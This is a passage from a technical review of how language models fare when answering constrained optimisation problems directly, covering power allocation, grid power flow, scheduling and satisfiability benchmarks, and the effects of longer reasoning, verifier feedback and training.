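Channels whose noise level is above the water level get no power. With noise levels of 1, 2 and 6 and a budget of 5, the water level is 4 and the channels get 3, 2 and 0. The optimal allocation always uses the whole budget, because extra power always increases the total data rate. An error in the water level changes the power of every active channel by the same amount. Setting it at 4.1 instead of 4 would use 5.2 units of power, which exceeds the budget.

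Guo and Bereyhi gave o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash 30 random instances of each size, with a budget of 0.4K. In the prompt, they stated the problem, explained that balanced levels tend to work better and asked for a bare list of K numbers. In single attempts, o4-mini gave valid answers (lists in the right format that met the constraints) for about half of the instances with 90 channels. Gemini 3 Flash gave valid answers for more than half of the instances at each size up to about 170 channels and more than a third up to 400, but none of its answers were optimal from 190 channels on. With 30 instances, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Both models did better with several attempts and feedback.

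On smaller instances, a common failure was an allocation that followed the water-filling pattern but slightly exceeded the budget. Guo and Bereyhi print an example from each model, with 150 channels and a budget of 60, and compare the first few powers with the exact optimum. o4-mini's powers total 60.4482. The nonzero powers that can be compared are all too high by 0.0044 to 0.0045, which is what a small error in the water level would produce. Over 80 to 100 active channels, an error of this size would add about 0.4 to the total, which could explain most or all of the overshoot.

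Gemini's powers add up to 60.0105. The powers printed in the paper match the optimum to four decimals, but rounding can't explain the total, because if all 150 values have four decimals, it can add at most 0.0075 and typically adds about 0.0004. At least one of the values that the paper does not print must contain a larger error.

On larger instances, most failures were lists of the wrong length, especially for o4-mini from 100 channels upwards. Gemini kept to the right length up to larger sizes, but on very large instances it also added text or used the wrong separators. A bare list doesn't show how many entries the model has already written, so the model has to keep count internally. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter stays accurate when the model writes it out at every step, where Sinha and colleagues' running sum fails. It contrasts this with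 another experiment in which an unwritten count became inaccurate. Asking for numbered entries might therefore prevent some of these failures.

The models did worse when the objective was the data rate per unit of total power, which includes a fixed amount that the equipment consumes. Finding the exact optimum for this version requires solving a series of water-filling problems. With only 40 channels, o4-mini found the optimum in one instance in 30.

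### Finding the nearest feasible point

Guo and Bereyhi's third problem is a projection with an equality constraint. The model receives a target point with K coordinates and must find the closest point that has no negative coordinates, keeps one weighted sum below a limit, and makes another weighted sum equal a given number. Single attempts produced too few valid answers to compare, so the researchers allowed five attempts with feedback and tested only Gemini 3 Flash. With a tolerance of 10^-3 for the equality, the share of instances with a valid answer fell from 93.3% at K = 30 to 13.3% at K = 60. The valid answers were usually optimal, so the model's main difficulty was meeting the constraints.

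Rounding alone can't explain such a steep fall. Doubling the number of values increases the typical rounding error by only 41%. If rounding were the only problem, a rate of 93% at K = 30 would still be about 80% at K = 60. The likelier cause is arithmetic mistakes, since every check of the equality involves K multiplications and a long sum. The token limit may also have contributed. In a trace that Guo and Bereyhi print for K = 40, Gemini set up the right equations but ran out of tokens before finishing the calculation.

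### Power balance in an electricity grid

Bernier and colleagues tested six open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on optimal power flow, which means choosing how much power each generator in a grid should produce to minimise cost. At each junction in the grid, called a bus, the power coming in must equal the power going out, and the voltages at neighbouring buses determine how much power flows between them. Generator outputs and bus voltages also have simple limits. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples followed by a new case, and checked only the answers that a program could read.

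Without any training on the task, all the models met at least 99.9% of the generator limits and 98.4% of the voltage limits in grids with 14 and 30 buses. Power balance was a different matter:

| Model | Buses in balance, 14-bus grid (%) | Buses in balance, 30-bus grid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.2 | 0.1 |
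| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.4 | 0.2 |

These results are consistent with equalities being harder to satisfy than bounds. A model can meet a voltage limit by copying a typical value from the examples, but power balance depends on the voltages at several buses at once. The overall score hides this difference because power balance makes up about 40% of the checks. A model that meets every limit but balances no bus still scores about 60%, and the models all scored 55 to 60%.

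Power balance is also very sensitive to small errors. The power flowing along a line is approximately the difference between the voltage angles at its ends, divided by the line's reactance. With a reactance of 0.05, an error of 0.001 in the angle difference changes the flow by 0.02, or 2 megawatts in the units usual for such grids. The example answers in the prompt have only three decimals. Bernier and colleagues do not state how large an imbalance they allowed, so some failures may be near misses caused by rounding. The models are also small by current standards, and the results don't show how a leading model would do.

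### Looser tolerances and final corrections

Some of these answers would be easy to make feasible. Multiplying all of o4-mini's powers by 60/60.4482 brings the total back to the budget, keeps every power at zero or above, and reduces the data rate only slightly. If a constraint has only positive weights and an upper limit, rounding every value down instead of to the nearest decimal prevents rounding from breaking it. Someone with a budget of 60 could also leave a margin by asking the model to use no more than 59.5, so that an overshoot of 0.45 would still be within the budget.

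A looser tolerance may also be reasonable if the real limit is not exact. A total of 60.0105 exceeds the budget by less than 0.02%, which may be less than the equipment can measure. But the tolerance has to be based on the application, because loosening it just to make more answers pass doesn't change the answers. The benefit of a looser tolerance may also not last as problems grow. In the projection problem, Guo and Bereyhi tried tolerances from 10^-4 to 10^-2 and found that a looser one raised the share of valid answers, but the share still fell about as steeply with size.

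Rescaling works for the power budget because there is only one total to correct and no channel has a guaranteed minimum. If channels had minimums, scaling down could push some of them too low. When several totals share variables, correcting one can violate another. The general repair is to find the nearest point that meets all the constraints. This is Guo and Bereyhi's projection problem, which a solver handles easily but Gemini 3 Flash mostly failed at K = 60. Rescaling also can't supply missing entries in a list, and it usually turns whole numbers into fractions.

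In an electricity grid, raising or lowering total generation can correct the overall balance but not the balance at each bus. A conventional program can keep most of the model's proposed generator outputs and calculate voltages that balance every bus, if such voltages exist. Those voltages may be outside their limits, in which case the generator outputs would have to change too.

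## Why is it hard for a language model to satisfy all constraints together?

Better arithmetic would fix an answer that exceeds a power budget by 0.4. It would help much less with schedules and rosters, where the difficulty is making many choices that fit together. Some failures happen earlier, when the model misunderstands the problem.

### How errors multiply

The simplest explanation is that small risks add up across constraints, just as they do across the steps of a calculation. If a model meets each of n constraints with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability p^n. The multi-mode projects in SCHEDBench, the scheduling benchmark by Sharma and Sharma, have 740 constraints on average. With p = 0.999, the chance of a feasible schedule is:

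```
0.999^740 ≈ 0.48
```

To get 95% of such schedules right, a model would need p = 0.99993.

A model can get almost all of an answer right and still fail, because one broken constraint makes the whole answer infeasible. On SCHEDBench's plainly worded instances, Claude Opus 4.6's typical schedule broke about one constraint for every 14 entries, such as start times, and 18% of its schedules were feasible. Qwen3.5-397B's typical schedule broke about one for every 30 entries, and 39% of its schedules were feasible.

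One wrong start time can break several constraints at once, so violations are not independent. For the same average number of broken constraints, more schedules are feasible when the violations cluster. If each constraint has a 99.9% chance of being satisfied, a schedule with 740 constraints breaks 0.74 of them on average. About 93% of schedules would be feasible if broken constraints always came in groups of ten, compared with 48% if they broke independently. The number of constraints is also partly a matter of convention. The rule that a machine handles one job at a time can count as one constraint or, with 20 jobs, as 190 constraints on pairs of jobs.

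GPT-5.5's results on SCHEDBench don't fit the argument well. The model did far better on job-shop instances than on single-mode projects, even though the former have about twice as many constraints. If errors were independent, these results would mean that the model breaks about one job-shop constraint in 36,000 but one project constraint in 210. The formula doesn't explain why these error rates would differ by a factor of about 170.

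### Construction rules

Job-shop problems may be easier because a simple rule satisfies all their constraints. The planner keeps track of when each job finishes its latest step and when each machine becomes free, and starts the next step at the later of the two times:

```
start = max(time the job is free, time the machine is free)
end   = start + duration
```

The planner then sets both times to the new end. No two steps can overlap, whichever job goes next, so the planner never has to correct earlier steps. The largest SCHEDBench instance, with 100 jobs on 100 machines, has 10,000 steps, but each takes one comparison and one addition. Sharma and Sharma analyse only the final schedules, so whether GPT-5.5 worked this way is a guess.

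Project scheduling needs more bookkeeping. In the single-mode projects, activities share four resources, and each activity uses a certain amount of them while it runs. Before starting an activity, the planner has to know how much of each resource is free in every period until the activity ends. A 60-day project requires 240 running totals, one for each resource on each day, and an error in any of them can lead the planner to schedule an activity when too little of a resource is free.

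However, these projects also have a safe rule. They have no deadline, so a planner can run the activities one at a time, in any order that respects the precedence rules, and never exceed a resource limit. That would have worked on every hard single-mode instance, where GPT-5.5 nearly always failed. The model probably didn't do this because the prompt also asks for the shortest possible schedule, and running one activity at a time gives a very long one. Overlapping activities shortens the schedule but can exceed a limit.

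In multi-mode projects, running activities one at a time no longer guarantees a feasible schedule, because activities use up some resources permanently. If the planner picks modes that use a lot of these resources early on, the supply runs out however slowly the project proceeds. With about 30 activities, GPT-5.5's feasibility rate was 57% on single-mode projects and 31% on multi-mode ones, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 46% and 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, with 0% and 21%.

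### Early choices and dead ends

When no safe rule exists, the planner has to search. Suppose four items weigh 5, 4, 6 and 5 kilograms and must go into two boxes that hold 10 kilograms each. Someone who packs them in that order, putting each into the first box with enough room, will put the 5 and the 4 into box 1 and the 6 into box 2. The last 5 then fits in neither. Every earlier step respected the limits, but putting the 4 with the 5 was a mistake that became apparent only two items later.

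A solver can recover by backtracking. It returns to its latest choice, tries the alternatives and, if none works, goes back one choice further. In the example, the 6 fits only in box 2, so the solver goes back to the 4 and moves it to box 2. The 6 then fits there too, and the last 5 goes into box 1. The solver also records the combinations it has ruled out so that it doesn't try them again.

A language model can backtrack only by writing that an attempt has failed and continuing from an earlier choice, while the abandoned attempt remains in the text. If a search reaches 5,000 dead ends and the model writes 20 tokens for each, it needs 100,000 tokens, well over ConstraintBench's output limit.

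In some experiments, models ran out of tokens. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, gave several models small versions of three classic problems: graph colouring, the knapsack problem and the travelling salesman problem. They read 100 reasoning traces in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to solve a problem directly and failed to find the optimum. In 93 of them, the model reached the token limit before settling on an answer. It tended to generate as many candidate solutions as it could and check each intermediate result several times.

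Training a model to backtrack does not remove the limit. *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery* (2026) describes a model that learned to carry out a search in text and solved 96% of a set of logic puzzles about strings of bits. In 30 of its 62 failures, the trace ran past about 7,500 tokens before the model could state an answer. Another 29 were mistakes in the search itself, so a higher token limit would have helped with about half of the failures at most.

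### Heuristics in place of search

A model can also stop searching long before it reaches the limit. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used *OPT-Engine*, a benchmark that generates problems of any chosen size, to give DeepSeek-V3.2 travelling salesman problems with more and more cities, and examined what it wrote. With four cities, there are only three different round trips, and the model listed all three and added up their lengths. With eight cities, there are 2,520, and the model instead started from one city, always moved on to the nearest unvisited one, and tried to improve the resulting tour.

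The model's answers also got longer at first as the number of cities grew. Shortly before its accuracy collapsed, they began to get shorter, even though the problems were still getting harder. After that, their length stayed roughly flat. Chen and colleagues compare this to experts switching to quick approximations when an exact method would take too long. They print only two traces, so the evidence for a change of strategy is weaker than the evidence on length.

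For the travelling salesman problem, this switch mainly affects the quality of the answer. The share of optimal answers fell from 58% on the easy instances to 2% on the hard ones, while the share of feasible answers fell only from 73% to 64%. In a problem with tight limits, the same switch could produce a partial answer that can't be completed within those limits, as with the boxes.

Duchnowski and colleagues found further signs that models rely on quick rules. They compared the models with greedy heuristics, which always take the option that looks best at the moment and, for these three problems, always give a feasible answer. On randomly generated graphs with four to nine nodes, the greedy rule found an optimal colouring 98% of the time, while GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, did so 61% of the time. The researchers then built a second set from instances that the greedy rules fail to solve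 optimally, and GPT-4o's score on colouring fell to 25%. They conclude that models mostly follow a greedy strategy, although these instances may be harder for any method. DeepSeek-R1's score fell only from 100% to 98%.

### Hard for solvers and hard for models

Many constrained optimisation problems are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Most researchers believe none exists.

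Duchnowski and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The proof shows that if the length of their written reasoning can grow only polynomially with the size of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, no such model can find the optimum for every instance of an NP-hard problem unless its reasoning grows faster than polynomially.

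But the same theory limits solvers too, and it concerns how difficulty grows in the worst case, so it doesn't explain why a model fails with eight cities, which a solver handles in a moment. A problem can also be NP-hard to optimise even when feasible answers are easy to find. An empty knapsack always meets the weight limit, and a tour is easy to construct if every pair of cities has a road. With time windows, however, finding any valid route is itself NP-hard, which fits the much lower feasibility rates for such routes on the NLCO benchmark.

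Models also fail on problems that are not NP-hard. In ConstraintBench's crew assignment tasks, the variables are hours of work, which can be fractional, and the constraints are linear. Unless some tasks add yes-or-no conditions, these are linear programs, which solvers handle efficiently, yet the models failed almost every time. Their feasibility rate was highest on facility location, which is NP-hard. OPT-Engine includes a task of planning shipments from warehouses to stores, which also has efficient algorithms. Reasoning in text, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave feasible plans for 40% of the easy instances and none of the hard ones. Each shipment counts towards one warehouse's supply and one store's demand, so changing a shipment to correct one total also changes the other.

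Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, directly tested how solver effort relates to model accuracy. The experiments use the satisfiability problem, which has constraints but no objective. Each variable is true or false, each constraint requires at least one of a few variables to have a stated value, and the question is whether any assignment meets every constraint. Verma built two families of formulas that have no solution and are similar in size and in the number of constraints per variable, but differ in structure. With about 60 variables, the solver Glucose hit 51 times as many dead ends in one family as in the other.

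Three models were not consistently more accurate on the family of formulas that was easier for Glucose. Llama 3.3 was 20 percentage points more accurate on it and Mistral Large 3 was 17 points more accurate, but Llama 4 Maverick was 32 points less accurate. However, the test used formulas with only 12 to 30 variables. At 24 variables, the number of dead ends Glucose reached differed between the two families by a factor of about 3.6, so the 51-fold difference applies to much harder formulas than the ones in the test. The models also only had to state whether a solution exists, so they could have been right by guessing.

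Random formulas without a solution showed a more striking mismatch. Among the unsolvable formulas, they were the easiest for the solver Glucose, which reached about a dozen dead ends at these sizes, but the three models' accuracy on them was 27%, 0% and 2%. The reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra gave a verdict on 28 of them, each time after using up its 16,384 tokens, and its accuracy was 3.6%. Its accuracy on formulas that do have a solution was 100%.

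Proving that a formula has no solution requires ruling out every assignment, whereas a single working assignment proves that it has one. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that Llama and OLMo models often use the wrong method to establish that there is no solution. When they wrongly claimed that a formula had a solution, their traces contained more checking of individual candidates and less searching for a contradiction. Llama3-70B's accuracy fell from 53% on formulas with a solution to 16% on those without. The same weakness would hurt any search, because deciding to abandon a partial plan requires recognising that it cannot be completed successfully.

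Language models may still be capable of backtracking. Verma cites a 2025 proof by Pan and colleagues that a transformer can decide a standard form of the satisfiability problem by backtracking in its written reasoning. The proof shows that a suitable network exists, but not whether ordinary training produces one.

### Which constraints the answers broke

Search can't be the whole problem if a model has misunderstood what it is searching for. Tso and colleagues sorted the 4,314 broken constraints on ConstraintBench by apparent cause. Their categories follow the benchmark's domains, so the number of infeasible answers behind each one can be worked out from the feasibility rates:

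| Apparent cause | Domains | Broken constraints | Infeasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread structure | Project planning, crew assignment | 2,758 | 229 |
| Invented identifiers | Bin packing | 691 | 88 |
| Specific rules ignored | Vehicle routing, portfolio, shift scheduling | 615 | 145 |
| Budgets and capacities exceeded, often slightly | Facility location, order fulfilment | 105 | 43 |
| Miscellaneous | Production mix, job-shop scheduling | 145 | 48 |

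The last row is based on the assumption that the miscellaneous cases come from the two domains that the paper doesn't put in any other category. The answers include the 22 attempts with no readable result.

Misread structure accounts for 64% of the broken constraints but only 41% of the infeasible answers, because one misunderstanding can break a constraint for every task in a plan. In order fulfilment, by contrast, infeasible answers broke only about one constraint each, typically a minimum order quantity or a condition attached to a supplier. Specific rules account for 14% of the broken constraints but 26% of the infeasible answers, so counting broken constraints understates their importance.

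The causes are also less certain than the labels imply, because Tso and colleagues inferred them from the verifier's error messages. A message that a delivery arrived outside its time window doesn't show whether the model forgot the window or tried to meet it and failed. For crew assignment, they give two explanations. When describing the domain, they say that each constraint is easy to meet alone but that the constraints interact so densely that meeting them all is difficult. When analysing the failures, they suggest that the models could not parse the problem. The wide variety of broken rules is compatible with either explanation. For project planning and bin packing, unclear prompts may have contributed to the failures.

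### Familiar problems in unfamiliar form

If a model solved the underlying mathematical problem, the wording would make no difference. Verma tested this with the pigeonhole problem, a textbook impossible task in which n + 1 pigeons must each have their own hole but there are only n holes. Renaming the variables and shuffling the constraints leaves the logic unchanged, but it cut Llama 3.3's accuracy from 100% to 7%. Llama 4 Maverick's answers changed for only one of the five formulas, mainly because it got the other four wrong in both forms.

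Duchnowski and colleagues designed their dataset, EHOP, around the same question. Each instance appears in its textbook form and in three everyday versions. Graph colouring, for example, becomes the task of dividing students into as few groups as possible without putting friends together. Each version also has an inverted form. In inverted colouring, two nodes may share a colour only if a line connects them, and the researchers swap connected and unconnected pairs so that the correct answer stays the same. The table shows how often GPT-4o, prompted to think step by step, and DeepSeek-R1 found the optimum:

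| Problem | Model | Textbook (%) | Everyday (%) | Inverted textbook (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | GPT-4o | 60.7 | 54.2 | 1.3 |
| Graph colouring | DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 38.0 |
| Knapsack | GPT-4o | 48.0 | 46.2 | 50.7 |
| Knapsack | DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 67.3 |
| Travelling salesman | GPT-4o | 31.3 | 29.6 | 17.3 |
| Travelling salesman | DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7 | 22.7 | 28.0 |

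Everyday wording usually lowered the models' share of optimal answers only slightly, while inverting the rule of graph colouring lowered it greatly. Few of these errors seem to come from overlooking the change and solving the textbook problem. With a worked example in the prompt, only about 10% of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems would have been optimal for the original. In most cases, telling the models which textbook problem the task resembled did not close the gap. The rates count only optimal answers, so some of the answers marked wrong were feasible but poor. Newer models may be less sensitive to these changes.

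In SCHEDBench, the changes to the wording were milder. Shuffling the constraints had the clearest effect. It changed the number of constraints Llama 4 Maverick broke per entry by a median of 0.116, compared with 0.075 between one shuffled text and another. For GPT-5.4, the two figures were 0.041 and 0.025. The standard order therefore seems to affect these models' answers, though the measure doesn't show whether shuffling made a given answer better or worse. All five models with a clear effect had feasibility rates below 12% even on the plain texts. New names alone had no clear effect on any model, and rephrasing had a clear effect only on Llama 4 Maverick.

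GPT-5.5's heavy loss on single-mode projects came when Sharma and Sharma combined all the changes. One possible reason is that the library behind these instances numbers each activity after its predecessors, so a planner who works through the list in order can't break a precedence rule. If the plain texts keep this numbering, a model could still get the order from the numbers when the sentences are shuffled, or from the sentence order when the activities are renamed, but the two changes together remove both clues. This would also explain why GPT-5.5 lost nothing on job-shop problems, where the order of the jobs carries no such information. Sharma and Sharma did not test this explanation.

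Chen and colleagues found no such sensitivity in OPT-Engine. They described the same instances in three styles, from simple to technical, and accuracy hardly changed. But their most difficult wording of the travelling salesman problem calls it a "canonical TSP" and asks for the shortest Hamiltonian tour (a round trip through all cities). These terms are rarer, but they identify the exact textbook problem.

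Adding one or two simple constraints had a much larger effect. In the travelling salesman problem, the researchers removed one road and required the tour to use exactly one of two others. In the knapsack problem, they required the hiker to take exactly one of two items and reduced the capacity by 2 kilograms if the hiker took a third item. These additions hardly change the amount of computation needed, but DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy dropped clearly. It also dropped when the model wrote code for a solver to do the search, and some of the failed attempts left a constraint out of the formulation.

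## Can longer reasoning, feedback or training make direct answers reliable?

Most of the results so far come from a single attempt by a general-purpose model, sometimes with hardly any written reasoning. Longer reasoning, a verifier that sends faulty answers back for another try, and training on one type of problem have each raised feasibility considerably in some experiments. A small trained model has reached 100% on six textbook problems. The results closest to 100% rely on a program that checks the answers and discards the infeasible ones.

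### Longer reasoning

In September 2026, Jeon and colleagues reported testing GPT-5.4 on the same 500 nurse rosters in three settings. Each roster is a table with a row for each nurse and a column for each day, and the model must enter "day", "late", "night" or "off" in every cell. The rules fix some shifts, link others and limit how often or in what order shifts can occur. Only one completed table meets all the rules. The default prompt asked for the table alone. The step-by-step prompt added a worked example and told the model to reason and then check its table against every rule. In thinking mode, the model reasoned at length before answering the default prompt.

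| GPT-5.4 setting | All rosters feasible (%) | Easiest quarter (%) | Hardest quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 15.8 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 51.0 | 91.2 | 14.4 |
| Thinking mode | 86.0 | 92.0 | 77.6 |

Every row uses the same model and rosters, so this is much better evidence for the value of reasoning than comparisons between benchmarks. Thinking mode works better than a step-by-step prompt on the hard rosters, but only about as well on the easiest ones, where a solver hits at most one dead end.

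On job-shop problems, GPT-5.4's share of optimal schedules rose from 11% by default to 30% with the step-by-step prompt and 77% in thinking mode. The 77% is an average over small instances, and the rate fell as they got larger. The model found the optimum for every instance with three jobs and three machines, 73% of those with five of each, 40% with six and none with eight. A solver had proved the optimum for every instance. Longer reasoning raised the size at which the model failed, but eight jobs on eight machines is still a small problem.

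Jiang and colleagues ran three models on the NLCO benchmark with their reasoning modes off and on. The results for the large instances were:

| Model | Feasible, off / on (%) | Optimal, off / on (%) | Tokens per answer, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 48.9 / 69.4 | 7.8 / 25.5 | 3,328 / 12,351 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 37.4 / 79.7 | 4.0 / 38.2 | 4,283 / 26,449 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.5 / 92.9 | 31.1 / 54.1 | 4,019 / 19,403 |

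Even with reasoning off, the models had instructions to think step by step, so the gains are improvements over ordinary written reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's gain may come from a higher output limit, since its answers were limited to 8,192 tokens with reasoning off.

The researchers also plotted how many instances each model solved within a given number of tokens. For a budget of B tokens, the height of the curve is:

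```
d(B) = instances solved with at most B tokens / all instances
```

Feasibility rises fast at small token budgets and then levels off. Optimality rises more slowly and levels off well below feasibility. Jiang and colleagues conclude that extra tokens mainly help a model meet the constraints, and only up to a point. However, the curves count the tokens each model happened to use. Nobody made the models continue, so a curve must be flat once the token budget B exceeds the length of the longest answers. The curves therefore don't show what more reasoning would have done for the instances a model got wrong.

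The results for individual problems are better evidence that generating more tokens is not enough to make answers feasible. In strip packing, rectangles must fit into a strip of fixed width while using as little of its length as possible. The models generated an average of 15,800 tokens on small instances and 22,300 on large ones, yet their feasibility rate fell from 53% to 15%.

### Feedback from a verifier

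In a feedback loop, a verifier checks the model's answer and sends back a message about what is wrong. The model then tries again with the whole conversation as input. Guo and Bereyhi used such a loop for their power-allocation problem, in which a model divides a power budget among K channels. If the model lists the wrong number of powers, the message gives the actual and required numbers. If the powers exceed the budget, the message gives their total and the limit. The total is very useful because the models tended to make mistakes when adding up the powers. Once a model has the correct total, it only has to reduce its values a little.

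With up to five attempts, Gemini 3 Flash gave valid answers for more than 90% of the instances with 200 channels. o4-mini's success rate stayed above 50% up to 130 channels, but with a single attempt it had fallen to about 50% at 90 channels. Each attempt takes seconds or longer, while the exact algorithm for this problem takes milliseconds.

When an answer is feasible but not optimal, the verifier reports the answer's data rate and the best rate so far, and prompts the model for a better answer. It stops when the model reaches the optimum, which is computed by the exact algorithm and not shown to the model. Someone without a solver couldn't use this stopping rule and would have to accept the best feasible answer after a few tries.

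Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts and not from the messages. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Guo and Bereyhi compared five attempts with feedback to a single attempt, so their results can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts. If each attempt independently has probability p of producing a valid answer, the chance that at least one of five is valid is 97% when p is one half and 87% when p is one third. Gemini's single-attempt rate was still above one third at 200 channels, so five fresh attempts without feedback might also have produced a valid answer about 90% of the time.

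Jeon and colleagues tested feedback on logic puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on such puzzles. After each answer, a program identified the clues it violated, and the model could revise up to three times. Accuracy rose only from 34.6% to 36.6%. When the model had to find the violated clues itself, accuracy fell from 34.6% to 26.2%.

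This is a harsh test, because the model is small and its training didn't include revising answers. But the messages are also less helpful than in power allocation, where a total of 60.4 against a limit of 60 shows how far off the answer is and in which direction. A violated clue shows that something is wrong, but the entry to change may be elsewhere in the table, and changing it can violate other clues.

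Feedback about the objective alone has mixed effects on feasibility. In *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 with OPRO, a method from Yang and colleagues (2023) that shows a model its earlier solutions and their scores. Feasibility rose from 50% to 85% in the orienteering problem, where a traveller collects as much value as possible within a distance limit, but stayed at 21% in vehicle routing with load limits.

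### Repeated attempts

The formula above unrealistically assumes that the attempts are independent and that every instance has the same p. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the instances and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, for which the formula predicts 97% success after five attempts. The real figure is about 70%, because five attempts solve almost all of the easy instances but only 41% of the hard ones. A model that has misread a rule may also make the same mistake on every attempt.

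This effect was large for Jeon and colleagues' trained Llama model. It filled in 13.8% of the nurse rosters correctly in one attempt, and choosing the best of about eight samples raised this to only 14.0%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of eight would have been correct about 70% of the time. On job-shop problems, ten samples raised the share of optimal schedules from 45% to 63%. This gain may be larger because a job-shop problem can have many optimal schedules while each roster has only one solution, but 63% is still far below the 99.7% expected from independent attempts. On NLCO, Jiang and colleagues tried up to eight samples with four models and found that most of the gain came from the first few.

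In a feedback loop, each attempt depends on the earlier ones because the model sees its previous answers. This lets it make a small correction instead of starting again, but seeing earlier mistakes can also lead to more of them. In the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models without written reasoning made more mistakes when the conversation already contained some.

A correct verifier ensures that nobody uses an infeasible plan by accident, whatever the success rate. If all attempts fail, the user knows that they failed. But someone has to write the constraints as code for the verifier, which is a large part of the work that direct answering is supposed to avoid.

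Verifying answers also doesn't show whether the best one so far is optimal. In the workshop example from the first section, suppose three attempts give 3 desks and 1 cabinet, 2 desks and 2 cabinets, and 3 cabinets with no desks. All three plans pass, with profits of 19, 18 and 12, but the checks don't reveal that 4 desks would earn 20. Proving that no plan earns more than 20 requires an argument about all feasible plans, which more samples don't supply.

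### Training on solved examples

The best results for direct answering come from models that Jiang and colleagues trained in 2025. They trained a separate version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for each of seven problems. They used specialised solvers to produce good solutions to 500,000 instances of each problem, turned these into text, and trained the model to write the solution directly, without intermediate reasoning. The prompts include precomputed hints, such as the two nearest neighbours of each city.

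After this stage, the model often wrote good solutions that slightly exceeded a limit, such as a route that was a little too long. The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to the same problem and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, for an answer in the right format is:

```
reward = w_0 + Σ w_i c_i + α / (1 + gap)
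```

Here c_i is 1 if the answer meets constraint i and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights w_i and α set how much each part counts. An unreadable answer scores 0. This stage used at most 3,200 instances per problem. In use, the trained model writes eight answers, and a program keeps the best feasible one.

| Problem | Feasible after solved examples (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | Best of eight (%) | Average gap, best of eight (%) |
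|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 89 | 91 | 100 | 1.07 |
| Orienteering | 54 | 92 | 100 | 1.85 |
| Vehicle routing with load limits | 59 | 80 | 100 | 4.53 |
| Maximum independent set | 80 | 83 | 94 | 1.04 |
| Minimum vertex cover | 98 | 98 | 100 | 1.29 |
| Flow-shop scheduling | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.03 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8.20 |

The model reached 100% feasibility on all three routing problems, but only with the sampling step. In single attempts, one in five of its vehicle routes was infeasible. The exception is the independent set problem, which means choosing as many points in a network as possible so that no two are linked. All eight attempts failed for 6% of its instances, although 83% of single attempts were feasible. If the attempts were independent, all eight would almost never fail.

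The gaps also grow with instance size. In vehicle routing, the average gap was 1.7% for instances with 10 to 30 locations and 7.2% for those with 70 to 100. In job-shop scheduling, it rose from 2.9% on small instances to 16.3% on large ones. On a standard set of job-shop instances with 20 jobs and 20 machines, the gap was 23.3% with eight samples and still 20.0% with 64.

These are impressive results for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers in about ten seconds. Jiang and colleagues report that it also beats systems in which a model writes solver code, particularly on large instances. But the results apply to seven textbook problems with few kinds of rules. A delivery company that also has time windows, driver breaks and customers who must not share a van might need a new set of solved examples, which would require a solver that can already handle the problem. Training makes most sense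 for a company that solves the same type of problem many times a day.

The way a model generates its answer also affects how much it learns. Jeon and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the same 30,000 solved rosters. Neither had solved any rosters before training. Afterwards, Llama 3.1, which writes from left to right, filled in 13.8% of the test rosters correctly. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, can fill in the cells in any order and starts with those it is most confident about. It reached 73.0%, or 76.4% with a procedure that searches among possible entries and undoes doubtful ones. The gap between the models fits the idea that committing to early entries is a large part of the difficulty, although GPT-5.4 in thinking mode did even better while writing from left to right.

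### Training on power flow

Training helped much less with power flow, where a model sets the generator outputs and voltages in an electricity grid. Bernier and colleagues trained three models on solved examples, which made their answers easier to read and numerically closer to the optimum. But power still balanced at fewer than 5% of the buses. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on two reasoning models:

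| Model | Grid | Buses in balance, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 14 buses | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 30 buses | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 3.1 8B | 14 buses | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 3.1 8B | 30 buses | 10.6 | 24.6 |

Only one of the four cases improved substantially, and three quarters of its buses were still out of balance. With one power line disconnected, that model's share of balanced buses fell from 24.6% to 17.8%.

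The reward may be part of the problem. It gives 0.5 points for a readable answer, plus the share of constraints that the answer meets. The models already met nearly all the generator and voltage limits, so they earned most of the points from the start. The remaining points depend on power balance, but a bus counts only if its imbalance is below the tolerance. An answer that halves every imbalance may earn nothing extra. Bernier and colleagues suggest more detailed rewards as future work.

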